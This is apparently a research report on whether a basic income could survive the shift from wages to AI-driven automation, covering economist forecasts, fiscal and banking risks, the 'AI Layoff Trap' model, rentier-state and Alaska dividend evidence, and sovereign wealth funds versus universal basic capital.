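An economy in which machines do most of the work might be rich enough to support everyone, but the transition to it could still be unstable. Wages could disappear before governments were ready to replace them, and a recession in the meantime could shrink the output needed to fund the payments. Most economists surveyed on the subject do not expect mass unemployment, though many say they are unsure.

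### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that deals most directly with a basic income. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. One question was about paying every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent value-added tax. Economists split almost evenly, with 37.4 percent in favour and 38.2 percent against, while the public favoured it by 47.9 to 30.3 percent. Because the question combined the payment with the tax, some opponents may have objected mainly to the tax.

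The median economist thought the scheme would leave GDP growth unchanged but reduce labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, by 2 percentage points, or about 5.5 million people.

On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was only 6 percent. They expected a much larger change in labor force participation, from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. The AI specialists were more pessimistic and expected 8 percent unemployment in 2050 under the same scenario. Karger and colleagues calculate that economists disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. These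 forecasts predate most of AI's progress in 2026.

Shorter polls show similar uncertainty. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). A month later the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Eight expected none, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to figures reproduced in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab reported that a panel run by the job site Indeed was more pessimistic about the next year, with 52 percent expecting AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment and 35 percent expecting a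 gain.

None of these surveys asked whether moving people from wages to transfers would destabilise the economy. The closest thing to a collective warning is a July 2026 statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes one of the statement's organisers, Anton Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, as saying that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

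### The labour market in late 2026

Hiring in the United States had stalled by November 2026, but few people were unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics described as essentially no change, and the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Employment changed little in every major industry. The unemployment rate fell from 4.1 percent in October because the labour force shrank by 178,000, as Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported. The bureau also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October.

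Companies blame AI for few layoffs compared with ordinary turnover. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025 and that AI was a main reason in over half of the cases. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Individual companies can still make large cuts. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But a company that hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame AI, and Semafor reports that many economists suspect this has happened.

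### Revenue falls first

Suppose a company replaces 1,000 workers who each earn $60,000. It spends $90 million on machines, which then cost $10 million a year to run. The government had been collecting 25 percent of the workers' pay. It taxes profit at 21 percent, lets the company deduct the machines at once from its other profits, and pays the workers half their old wages for six months. If none of them finds another job, the government's budget changes as follows:

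| Change from before, in $ millions | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | −15.0 | −15.0 |
| Corporate tax | −8.4 | +10.5 |
| Unemployment benefits | −15.0 | 0 |
| Total | −38.4 | −4.5 |

The first year is by far the worst for the government's budget, because the company deducts its investment just as the workers claim benefits. If competitors automate too and prices fall, the extra corporate tax in later years disappears, although customers will spend the money they save on something else that the government can tax. The example leaves out taxes paid by the people who build the machines, which would reduce the first-year loss if they worked in the same country.

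A basic income funded from wages can lose that funding as automation eliminates jobs. In 2016 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to pay each adult 2,500 francs a month. The government had estimated that it would cost 208 billion francs a year, and expected to recover 128 billion of that by deducting up to 2,500 francs a month from each person's earnings.

A government with good credit can borrow to cover such a gap. Suppose a tenth of American workers, about 17 million people, lost their jobs for five years. At today's levels, the federal government would lose roughly $350 billion a year in taxes on labour, and paying each of these workers $12,000 a year would cost another $200 billion annually. Borrowing this money would add about 9 percent of GDP to the debt over the five years. Borrowing to pay every adult $12,000 a year for the same period would add roughly 50 percent of GDP. The United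 States could therefore probably afford to support the people who lost their jobs before the gains from automation arrived, but starting a full UBI early would require new taxes. Poorer countries, which pay more to borrow, would be less able to do either.

### Income moves to people who save more

If $100 of income moves from workers who spend $90 of it to owners who spend $40, shops lose $50 in sales. Their staff and suppliers then earn less, so sales can fall at other businesses too.

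A basic income funded by taxing owners reverses part of this drop in spending. Each dollar it moves from owners back to workers raises spending by 50 cents. But if the payment replaces only a fifth of lost wages, as $12,000 does for someone who earned $60,000, it restores only $10 of the $50 in lost spending. The other $40 has to come from investment or from people who borrow more because interest rates have fallen.

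### Retirement can absorb slow change

Dynan and colleagues point out that when demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, so employers need fewer layoffs. In an occupation with a million workers, of whom 3 percent retire each year, employers could halve the workforce in about 23 years without layoffs by not replacing retirees. If AI halves it in three years, retirement accounts for only 87,000 of the 500,000 lost jobs.

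Even when an occupation declines gradually, it hurts people who trained for it and never find work in it. The decline may therefore reduce openings for young people long before it causes unemployment among older workers.

Economists expect labour force participation to fall faster at first if AI improves very quickly. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, it falls by about 0.7 percentage points a year until 2030 and by about 0.2 a year after that. Some of this decline is people retiring as the population ages.

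### A basic income does not cover a mortgage

A worker who takes home $62,000 a year might spend $24,000 of it on mortgage payments. If the worker loses the job, a $12,000 basic income covers half of those payments and leaves nothing for food. Two unemployed adults could cover the payments between them, with nothing left over. A scheme can therefore meet everyone's basic needs, as its designers define them, and still leave many households unable to make the payments they committed to when they had a salary.

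This is more likely to matter if AI replaces well-paid office workers. In the Clark Center's poll, more than half of the economists thought AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

When households miss mortgage payments, their banks can get into trouble too. A bank might hold $100 of mortgages, funded with $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money. If 10 percent of borrowers default and the bank recovers 60 cents on the dollar by selling their homes, it loses $4 and survives. But if many people in the same city have to sell at once, prices fall. If 15 percent of borrowers default and the bank recovers only 40 cents on the dollar, it loses $9, which is more than its owners' $8, and it fails. Surviving banks would then lend less, including to companies that had nothing to do with AI.

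Payments based on a person's old salary fit these debts better. Karger and colleagues also asked about unemployment benefits worth 75 percent of a displaced worker's previous pay for up to 18 months, with insurance against lower wages in the next job. This policy was supported by 62.3 percent of economists, far more than supported UBI. It gives people time to sell a house or find work, but it is temporary and doesn't help people who have never had a job.

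### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to show why companies might not slow down automation even if every one of them could see that it threatened their own sales.

In the model, N identical companies sell to the same market, and each chooses what fraction of its jobs to automate. The choice depends on three quantities, which are easiest to measure as fractions of a worker's pay:

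- s is the yearly saving when AI replaces a worker.
- ℓ is the spending that the whole industry loses when a worker is replaced and has less to spend.
- k is how quickly automation gets harder. Converting the next job costs k times the fraction of jobs that the company has already automated.

Suppose a worker costs $100,000 and AI costs $70,000, so s is 0.3. Displaced workers recover half of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and people spend 40 percent of their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then costs the industry $20,000 in sales, so ℓ is 0.2. If k is 0.5, the first job costs almost nothing to automate and the last costs $50,000.

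With ten companies, the one that replaces a worker keeps the entire $30,000 saving but loses only $2,000 in sales. Its nine competitors lose the other $18,000. It therefore goes on automating until the next job would cost $28,000 to convert:

(s − ℓ/N) / k = (0.3 − 0.02) / 0.5 = 0.56

If the ten companies decided together, they would count the full $20,000 and stop when the next job cost $10,000 to convert:

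(s − ℓ) / k = (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.20

They would all earn more at 20 percent than at 56 percent, but no company wants to be the one that holds back. For a company with 100 jobs, profit changes as follows, compared with no automation anywhere:

| | Its nine competitors automate 20% | Its nine competitors automate 56% |
|---|---|---|
| It automates 20% | +$100,000 | −$548,000 |
| It automates 56% | +$424,000 | −$224,000 |

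Automating 56 percent is more profitable for each company, whatever the other companies do. A monopolist would automate 20 percent, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. With two companies, each would automate 40 percent.

A basic income doesn't change this choice. If it adds $1 million to the industry's sales, each company gets $100,000 more whether it keeps its workers or replaces them. A displaced worker receives the same payment as everyone else but still spends $20,000 less on the industry's products than they would have with the job. A tax on profits doesn't help either, since a company that keeps 70 percent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead recommend a tax on each automated job, which in this example would be $18,000, the loss that falls on competitors. They also warn that a basic income could make things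 worse by attracting more companies into the market, though in this example doubling the number of companies only raises the automation rate from 56 to 58 percent.

They limit this conclusion to a UBI that simply adds to everyone's spending. The tax that funds the payment can reduce the loss of sales. With a 30 percent tax on wages, a worker who loses $50,000 of pay loses only $35,000 after tax, so the industry loses $14,000 in sales instead of $20,000. The government loses the other $15,000 in tax revenue, so the tax helps only if the government keeps up the payments despite that loss.

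### Does the trap exist outside the model?

The answer depends heavily on how much of their lost pay displaced workers recover. With everything else as before, the model gives:

| Share of lost pay recovered | Each company automates | Best rate for the companies together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 0% |
| 50% | 56% | 20% |
| 75% | 58% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 125% | 62% | 80% |

Better support for displaced workers hardly changes how much companies automate, but it makes more of that automation worthwhile. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, companies would automate too little, because most of the extra sales would go to their competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that building data centres and power plants could create such jobs, but they cite research on past layoffs that found large, lasting losses of earnings.

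The basic version of the model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Letting them spend half of their profits there lowers the automation rate only from 56 to 53 percent. The model's restriction to a single industry is a more serious limitation. When someone buys less of one product and more of another, the first industry loses sales but the economy as a whole may not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the danger, because layoffs in other industries also take away its customers. They are right if total spending falls, but that depends on investment and the central bank, and the model includes neither.

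Owners who don't spend their profits usually invest them. Money invested in a data centre goes to electricians and chipmakers, who then spend it. Total spending falls only if people want to save more than companies want to invest. During an AI boom the opposite is more likely, but booms end. If investors decided they had built too much, construction workers would lose their jobs while automation was still spreading through offices.

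The Federal Reserve could respond by cutting interest rates, and in late 2026 it had room to do so. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the slowdown in hiring with elevated interest rates and inflation, which does not fit well with a general shortage of demand. But rate cuts can take a year or more to have their full effect, and rates cannot go far below zero. Cuts also do little for people without an income, because banks rarely lend to them, so a central bank might keep total spending steady while displaced workers still lost their homes.

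Companies in the model always sell everything they make, so lower spending reduces prices and leaves output unchanged. Part of what the companies lose is therefore a gain for their customers, including anyone living on a basic income, but the companies' joint optimum excludes this gain. When prices adjust slowly, as they often do in practice, companies cut production and lay off more people. This would make the problem worse than in the model, but central banks know how to fight this kind of recession.

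Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for profits that fall while layoffs spread, because cheaper production would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that displacement has not been large or fast enough to produce this pattern, and describe their work as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

### The sceptics' case

Research on the whole labour market gives sceptics considerable support. An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier that year, Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said unemployment was rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but "much more slowly" than in others, as SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reported. Bourne thinks it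 is fruitless to debate an expensive new entitlement to solve "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen".

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to give people more leisure without causing mass unemployment, because many jobs will still require humans. In Marginal Revolution's *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), he adds that he is working harder because of AI.

There is more evidence of trouble among young workers, where a gradual decline would appear first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a young person's employer had adopted AI. Something else, such as high interest rates, may have caused part of it. Researchers also disagree about which jobs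 count as exposed. According to Fortune (2026), Slok counted five competing measures, each with different results.

Low unemployment is strong evidence that mass displacement had not begun by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if companies adopted AI that could do most jobs from start to finish. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but thought companies would take longer to reorganise around it, so low unemployment today is consistent with their forecasts of a large fall in labour force participation later. Much of that fall could also be missing from the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better warning sign, since few people of that age have retired.

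## Whether transfers would survive politically once labour loses its value

In a democracy, people who leave the labour force could still vote to defend a basic income. Several researchers doubt that votes would be enough. They argue that governments look after ordinary people largely because they need those people's work, and that a government without this need could let the payments shrink with little harm to itself.

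### The argument from bargaining power

The argument has three premises:

1. Workers won votes and welfare partly because states and employers needed them.
2. Full automation would remove that need.
3. Transfers would then depend on the goodwill of the people who own or control the machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies did some of this, and Kulveit and colleagues think it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, add that industrial work drew people into cities and made literacy more valuable,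 which made strikes easier to organise. They treat this as only part of the reason democracy spread.

Automation could weaken workers by making strikes less costly to owners. Suppose an economy produces $100 a day and output falls to $10 when the workers walk out. The owners lose $90 a day, so they have a strong reason to negotiate. If machines could produce $95 without the workers, a strike would cost the owners only $5 a day.

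Governments also depend on people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that could include their relatives, and an army that turns against a government can overthrow it. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both checks. They think elections might continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

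Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by looking at incentives. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people make them money or can threaten their power. Once AI brings in the money instead, spending on schools and welfare no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine also expect rivalry between countries to discourage a basic income, because a government that taxed its AI companies to fund one might fall behind governments that didn't.

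Trammell and Patel disagree with the view that political power will follow economic power, although Dynan and colleagues quote them as saying it. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could redistribute more easily after full automation, because it would no longer have to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people who aren't needed for production could still have power if they could cause enough destruction. They compare such power to exercise, which people once got from their jobs and now have to arrange for themselves. But they don't say how a society could give millions of people enough destructive power to be taken seriously without making it easy for a few to cause a disaster.

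### Oil states and Norway

The closest real cases are rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or minerals and so depend less on taxing their people. *Position*, the 2026 paper in favour of token taxes, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. Oman is a poor example, because its public services expanded quickly under Sultan Qaboos, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

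The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country had a single autocratic ruler and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income. In Equatorial Guinea, most people stayed extremely poor, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats rulers face. Other things being equal, they expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for a small circle, but a ruler who fears a revolt may buy support with welfare.

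This evidence supports part of the bargaining-power argument, because it suggests that pressure from ordinary people matters more than how much money a government has. It also weakens the common reply that somebody in a very rich economy would surely support everyone because it would cost so little. If output rose tenfold and a $15,000 payment rose only with prices, the payment would cost less than 2 percent of GDP. But the rulers of Equatorial Guinea could also have afforded basic healthcare, and they did not provide it.

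Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, yet it has remained a democracy and is one of the richest countries in the world. It saved its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Norway uses the returns for public services. If it instead paid out 4 percent of the fund each year, every resident would get about $12,000, as much as each adult would receive under the smaller American scheme in this report's examples.

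Drago and Laine think few countries could copy Norway, which was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an independent press when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with strong democracies did not. That is fairly good news for a basic income, since many of the countries likely to automate first already have elections and working courts. A high share of government revenue from AI companies, which Drago and Laine propose as a warning sign, would therefore not by itself show that democracy was in trouble.

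AI could have worse political effects than oil. Oil runs out, so even autocrats have some reason to educate people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But a small group can seize an oil field more easily than an industry with many competing companies. Competition might keep profits from AI models low, but the owners of robots and data centres could still receive most of the income.

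### Support for people who don't work

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic argument may be too fatalistic. They point out that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour employers don't value much, and that these transfers won't necessarily stop.

Pensions and disability benefits show that voters will support people who can't offer much work in return. But most workers expect to grow old, and any of them could become disabled, so they are partly insuring themselves. Someone who owned a thousand robots would have less reason to worry about needing a basic income. Pensioners have also usually worked, and have relatives who still do. The comparison is strongest if elections still decide policy, because people living on a basic income would be a majority of voters, which pensioners are not.

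Trammell and Ho also reply that taxpayers police one another. Suppose ten owners each owe $10 million a year. If one refuses to pay, the others' taxes fund courts that fine the refuser $30 million. Each owner is then better off paying, as long as they expect the rest to keep paying.

But if all ten stopped together, nobody would be left to fund the courts, and each would save $10 million. Today such a conspiracy would need help from judges, police officers and soldiers, most of whom are not rich. If machines did those jobs, the owners would have fewer people to persuade. Trammell and Ho recognise that an arrangement among the rich is a weak guarantee. By the same logic, they say, owners could support everyone else through philanthropy alone, if each cooperated only with owners who gave. A shock or a new deal among the owners could end this support, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes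 relying on it.

*Position* concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early would help, because officials would already be collecting the tax and voters would expect the money. But a later government could repeal the tax or stop raising the payments.

### Alaska's shrinking dividend

That is roughly what has happened in Alaska. Voters created the state's oil fund in 1976 by amending the constitution, and residents received their first dividend in 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. For more than three decades, a formula based on the fund's returns set the amount. In 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend. Politicians have set the amount ever since, although the formula is still in state law.

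| Year | Dividend per person | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last dividend before the veto |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoes about half |
| 2017 | $1,100 | The formula would have paid about $2,350 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Largest dividend in dollars |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Smallest dividend after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

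The amounts up to 2022 are from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. For 2017, Alaska Public Media (2017) calculated what the formula would have paid that year. The comparison for 2025 is from KYUK's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and the latest figure is from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

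In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against residents who had challenged the governor's veto. It held that the fund's income has to go through the normal yearly budget (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). The legislature decides how much to spend on dividends, and the governor can reduce that amount.

Alaska's dividend now competes with all other state spending. The fund is worth about $83 billion and in an ordinary year pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, while oil pays for about a third (Juneau Empire, 2025). The state has no income tax, so legislators who want a larger dividend must cut services, find new revenue or draw down savings. Lawmakers widely consider the old dividend formula unaffordable, according to Fortune (2025).

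In the latest budget, Alaska's governor asked for $2.37 billion for the 2026 dividend, roughly $3,500 a person. The state House approved enough for an estimated $1,500, and the final budget paid $1,000 before the energy supplement, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). News From The States (2026) reported that the House's Republican minority wanted the full dividend, while the majority coalition wanted to spend more on services.

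Cutting an equal payment takes a larger share of income from poor families. If the full dividend was $3,500, a family of four lost $9,200 in 2026, which is 23 percent of a $40,000 income but less than 5 percent of a $200,000 one. *The Friday column* (Keithley 2026), a blog that campaigns against the cuts, quotes the economist Matthew Berman as calling them "the most regressive tax ever proposed".

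The cuts to Alaska's dividend show that a legislature that needs money may take it from a payment it controls. They were not caused by labour losing its value, since most adults in Alaska still work. Voters have kept some influence, but not enough to restore the formula. The dividend has never stopped, and the Juneau Empire found that since 2020 lawmakers had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

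### Earned benefits

In 2025 the US Congress made large cuts to benefits, mostly in healthcare and food assistance for people with low incomes, but left Social Security, the public pension, alone. One explanation is that people see the pension as earned, because workers pay into the system through a payroll tax and their earnings determine what they get back. Dynan and colleagues warn that replacing much of that tax with general revenue would undermine this earned status. Other explanations are possible, though, since older people vote in large numbers and nearly everyone hopes to reach retirement.

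The protection for Social Security benefits is political rather than legal. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future benefits, so Congress can change them. Over the past few decades, Congress has raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, which reduces the monthly payment at any given retirement age.

People who had never had a job would lack even this protection for their basic income. Supporters could instead present the income as each citizen's share of something everyone owns, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. Alaska's experience suggests this approach helps a payment survive but doesn't stop politicians from cutting it.

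### The Swiss referendum

More than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, according to Nicholson in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. Nicholson thinks such schemes risk making citizens "passive beneficiaries" of a system they no longer take part in.

A simpler explanation for the result is that most full-time workers had little to gain and possibly something to lose. Under the model that the proposal's backers put forward, the state would have recovered most of the cost by deducting the payment from earnings, so anyone who earned more than 2,500 francs a month would have been no better off. The deductions would still have left 80 billion francs a year to find from existing benefits, spending cuts or new taxes.

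In a fully automated economy, most voters would have no earnings to deduct, so the same proposal would make them much better off. The referendum is therefore weak evidence of how people would vote after losing their wages. It is stronger evidence that voters may refuse to introduce a basic income while most of them still have jobs, which would make it hard to have one ready in time.

### How much control people have over capital

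A government could also give people a claim on the machines themselves. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital:

| Arrangement | What citizens control | What could stop the income |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate owners | Government stops taxing or paying |
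| Sovereign wealth fund | Company shares, through the state | Government keeps or spends the returns |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | People sell or lose their shares, or courts stop protecting them |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Their own shares, plus devices that can shut down some machines | Someone disables the devices |

Unlike a tax, a sovereign wealth fund can make a government a shareholder, able to vote on how a company is run and receive dividends even if the company moves abroad. This could be valuable for a country that imports its AI. Britain may struggle to tax an American company's profits, but a British fund that owned 5 percent of the company's shares would be entitled to 5 percent of its dividends, minus any tax the United States withheld.

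With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares directly, so a hostile legislature can't stop the payments by leaving them out of the budget. If Alaska divided its fund among its residents, each would own assets worth about $112,000. The state would have to tax or seize those assets, which would probably be harder than reducing a dividend.

More individual control does not always mean more collective control. If 300 million people each owned a tiny part of a company, few would study its plans or vote, but a fund that voted on behalf of all of them could have real influence. Trammell and Ho accept this and treat their ordering as a simplification.

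Trammell and Ho include kill switches to show how far the principle could go. Citizens could turn off their machines during a dispute, much as workers go on strike. This would give them leverage that didn't depend on courts, but Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks if the devices controlled critical infrastructure. Shutting down a power station, for example, could harm people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

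### Why not just give people cash?

People who wanted shares could buy them with their basic income, and others could spend all of it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital anyway:

- People may save too little, because they are used to relying on their ability to work or on the state.
- Widely held capital may protect everyone from domination by a few owners, so each person's savings also benefit their neighbours.
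- A large fund can invest more cheaply and buy into companies that are closed to small investors.

Protection from domination is the reason most directly relevant to whether a basic income would last. A person deciding whether to spend or invest $1,000 has little reason to consider how the choice affects the balance of power. But if everyone spends the money, a few owners may gain enough power to end the payments.

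### Why ownership might outlast a tax

Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why public ownership could be more durable than a higher tax on capital, the most obvious of which is political. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate with the president's support, but giving up shares that the public already owns would face greater political and legal obstacles. This durability matters more if owners of capital use their growing income to influence politicians.

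Alaska's experience only partly supports the idea that public ownership of assets protects people's income. The state still owns its fund and receives income from it, but residents have lost much of their dividend.

People might also see income from shares as earned, whereas taxes can look like taking from one group to give to another. A basic income paid from shares could therefore be easier to defend, though this may depend on whether people can see their own shares. A person with an account in their own name would probably notice a cut sooner than someone told that a national fund belongs to everyone.

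Companies can also avoid taxes more easily than they can avoid paying their owners. Suppose a company makes $100 in profit but records only $40 of it in the United States. A 20 percent American tax collects $8. If the government instead owns 20 percent of the shares, its part of the profit is $20, wherever the company records it. Any step that reduces the government's dividends also reduces those of the other shareholders.

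That protection has gaps. Founders who control a company could pay themselves large salaries or sell its best technology cheaply to another company they own outright. They could also keep reinvesting the profits for decades, so the public would own something valuable but receive little income from it.

Both taxes and ownership rely on courts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property before and could do so again. But a government that confiscated small shareholdings might alarm large shareholders too, since the same laws protect both. Rich people would, however, have less reason to object to cuts in a basic income they were paying for.

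### Acquiring the shares

A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would need $375,000 per person to provide a basic income of $15,000 a year. For the whole United States, that comes to almost $130 trillion, more than four times yearly GDP. Norway's fund is nearly this large per person, but Norway has fewer than six million people and a great deal of oil and gas.

The government could borrow to buy shares, but Dynan and colleagues call this a leveraged bet. If it borrowed $10 trillion at 4 percent and the shares earned 5 percent, it would make $100 billion a year, or about $300 a person. If the shares fell by 40 percent, it would still owe $10 trillion but hold shares worth only $6 trillion.

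Buying late also means missing most of the gains from AI. Suppose a share earns $5 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, so it costs $100. If they come to expect earnings of $15 because of AI, the price rises to $300. Whoever owned the share beforehand gains $200, while a government that buys it at the new price gets only the 5 percent return. Buying works better before investors recognise what AI can do, but then the government may pick the wrong companies.

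A tax that companies pay in shares avoids this problem. Each year, companies could give a public fund 2.5 percent of the shares it didn't yet own, a version of Altman's 2021 proposal in which the fund keeps what it receives. The fund would own 22 percent of those companies after 10 years and a third after 16. It could then collect a third of their profits, as a 33 percent tax would. This would be too slow for a transition that took only a few years, but a one-time payment of shares would be faster. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to require this of companies that make generative AI. Such a rule would have to define an AI company, which gets harder as banks and carmakers start to build their own models.

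### Companies outside the stock market

A fund that bought only publicly traded shares could miss some of the fastest growth. Trammell and Patel estimate that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They attribute this mostly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A company may not want to publish details that would help investors, because those details would also help its competitors.

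Suppose a company grows from $1 billion to $500 billion before it sells shares to the public, then doubles in value. Investors who bought in at $1 billion end up with 1,000 times their money, while a fund that buys at the public sale only doubles its money.

A public fund could invest earlier, but Dynan and colleagues expect this to be complex and to produce some prominent losses. Even if the fund did well overall, politicians might struggle to defend a failed investment of $10 billion. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for companies to go public, taxing private ones more heavily, or letting banks invest more of their customers' savings in fast-growing companies. Banks that did this might need stronger deposit insurance, so taxpayers would share the losses.

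### Political interference

A fund that owned a third of every large company would give the government great power over the economy. Politicians could use it to keep a factory open in a marginal district, reward friendly executives or pressure a newspaper's owners. To prevent this, the law could make the fund a passive investor. Dynan and colleagues note that critics would worry that such rules would weaken over time.

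In Trammell and Ho's ordering, the advantage of a sovereign wealth fund over a basic income is that the public gets some control over companies. A passive fund, which never uses its votes, gives up much of that control to the other shareholders. An independent board could vote on the public's behalf, but someone would have to appoint it.

A very large sovereign wealth fund could also make the government less dependent on its citizens, which is the problem the fund is meant to solve. If most state revenue came from the fund's dividends, the government would need its citizens no more than an oil state does. It could stop holding fair elections and keep its income, because it would already own the machines. Such a fund is therefore safest where democracy is already strong, as in Norway, and the risk is a reason to put at least some of the shares in people's own names.

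Shares usually earn more than government bonds because they are riskier. If budget rules let official forecasts count the higher expected return but ignore the risk, the fund will seem to make higher spending affordable, and Congress may have to cut that spending after a crash.

### When people sell their stake

Individual accounts give politicians less power, but people can lose what they own. Suppose everyone receives $100,000 in shares at age 18. At a 5 percent real return, the stake would be worth about $432,000 by age 48. Someone who sold it at 18 and spent the money would have nothing, could not earn it back in an economy without wages, and would have nothing to leave their children.

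People are most likely to sell shares when they need cash. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, during a severe economic crisis, and many of them sold the vouchers cheaply. If a government distributed shares during mass layoffs, many people could do the same, so it would probably have to pay a basic income at the same time.

Dynan and colleagues describe accounts that give people different amounts of control over their stake. In the most restrictive version, each person would hold a claim on a national fund. They could not sell the claim or borrow against it, and would exchange it for a regular income in old age. This would be cheap to run and hard to squander, but people might not feel that they owned anything. In the least restrictive version, young adults would receive shares in a broad index fund and could sell them whenever they liked, perhaps with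 a penalty for selling early. Versions in between would let people cash in part of their stake after certain life events.

A ban on selling would keep people from losing their income, but it would not keep ownership equal. Suppose two people start with the same stake, which earns 10 percent a year. One spends the whole return, and the other spends half and reinvests the rest. After 50 years the saver owns more than 11 times as much. If returns no longer fell as capital accumulated under full automation, as Trammell and Patel expect, the gap would keep growing.

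New generations would also need stakes of their own. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and using the money to add to small ones, starting with a grant for every baby. They expect this to reduce saving by less than a tax on living people's capital would, because people tend to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend themselves. But a government would have to collect the tax in every generation, from families that by then might own far more than everyone else.

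## Possible routes from wages to transfers

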